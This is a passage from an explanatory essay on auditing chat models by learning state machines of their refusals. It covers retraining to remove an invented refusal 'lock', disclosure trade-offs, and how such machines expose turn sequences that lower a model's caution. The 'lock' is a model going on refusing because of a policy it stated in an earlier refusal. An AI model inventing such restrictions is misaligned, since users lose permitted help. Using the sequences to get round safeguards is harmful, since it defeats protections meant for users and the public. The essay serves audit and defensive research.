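If the unwanted behaviour comes from the model itself, the developer can use the machine to select training conversations. To remove Locked, the developer would use conversations that follow the sequence hhbg, with many different messages from each input class, and train the model to answer the final message. The training set should also include conversations in which the model ought to keep refusing, such as hg and hhg, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse less often in general.

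A learned machine shows where behaviour changes, but not why. The invented lock could result from a filter, a standing instruction, or the model continuing a policy it stated in an earlier refusal. Each cause would need a different repair. To narrow down the cause, the developer can repeat the same sequence with the filter turned off, the instruction removed, or the earlier refusals replaced with neutral text.

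Retraining can also change transitions that the developer didn't intend to change, because a state is a set of histories, not a part of the neural network that the developer can adjust in isolation. The old machine therefore no longer reliably describes the model after retraining. The developer has to rerun the full test set and then relearn the machine, using messages that were not in the training data. Testing only the repaired transition would miss changes elsewhere, just as checking only hhbg would after shortening the history.

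De Ruiter and Poll's work on GnuTLS and Java is good evidence that relearning can confirm a software repair. For chat models, these options remain proposals, and no one appears to have published a test of a repair that started from a learned machine of refusals. A first experiment could use a small open-weight model with a deliberately added lock, since researchers would then know what the repaired machine should look like.

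### Helping people get round safeguards

A machine that shows which turns make a model more cautious also shows which turns make it less cautious. Anthropic raised this general problem in a statement quoted by Willison, saying it hid a safeguard in Fable 5 because visible ones can be probed. It added that hidden safeguards could have narrower targets and fewer false positives, but concluded that users should know which safeguards are in place.

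Providers could run the audits themselves. A provider can test a model before release, keep the version fixed, and include its filters in the test without triggering its own checks for misuse. But outsiders can't tell whether it reported everything. An independent auditor could choose the rules and replay a random sample of the results. Replaying a sample would take far fewer conversations than learning the whole machine.

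The other response is to limit what the auditor publishes. In a public report, the auditor could state which rules the model followed, how thorough the tests were, and whether harmless users can get stuck. Only the provider would receive the sequences that raise compliance with disallowed requests and the actual messages behind each input class. Withholding only the messages would help only partly, because a sequence of classes may be enough to suggest a strategy.

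Protocol researchers have dealt with similar risks. Maehren and colleagues tested only organisations that invite security research, waited at least 1.5 seconds after each connection, and reported the vulnerabilities to those responsible. They gave the machines pseudonyms when they published them. Pseudonyms would protect a chat model less well, because there are only a few leading models and anyone can query them. De Ruiter and Poll found a different machine for every TLS implementation, so a published machine can identify the implementation it came from.

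Secrecy also gives limited protection against a determined attacker, who could run the same free software for perhaps a few thousand dollars, unless the provider noticed and closed the account. An attacker needs only one working sequence, while a provider has to find and repair all of them, so a complete machine is probably more useful to the provider. This argument against secrecy is strongest when the provider can act on the results quickly. Bäumer and colleagues could publish working demonstrations of their attacks because the vendors had corrected versions available. If retraining a chat model takes months, or leaves similar sequences working, the auditor has good reason to withhold the details for longer.
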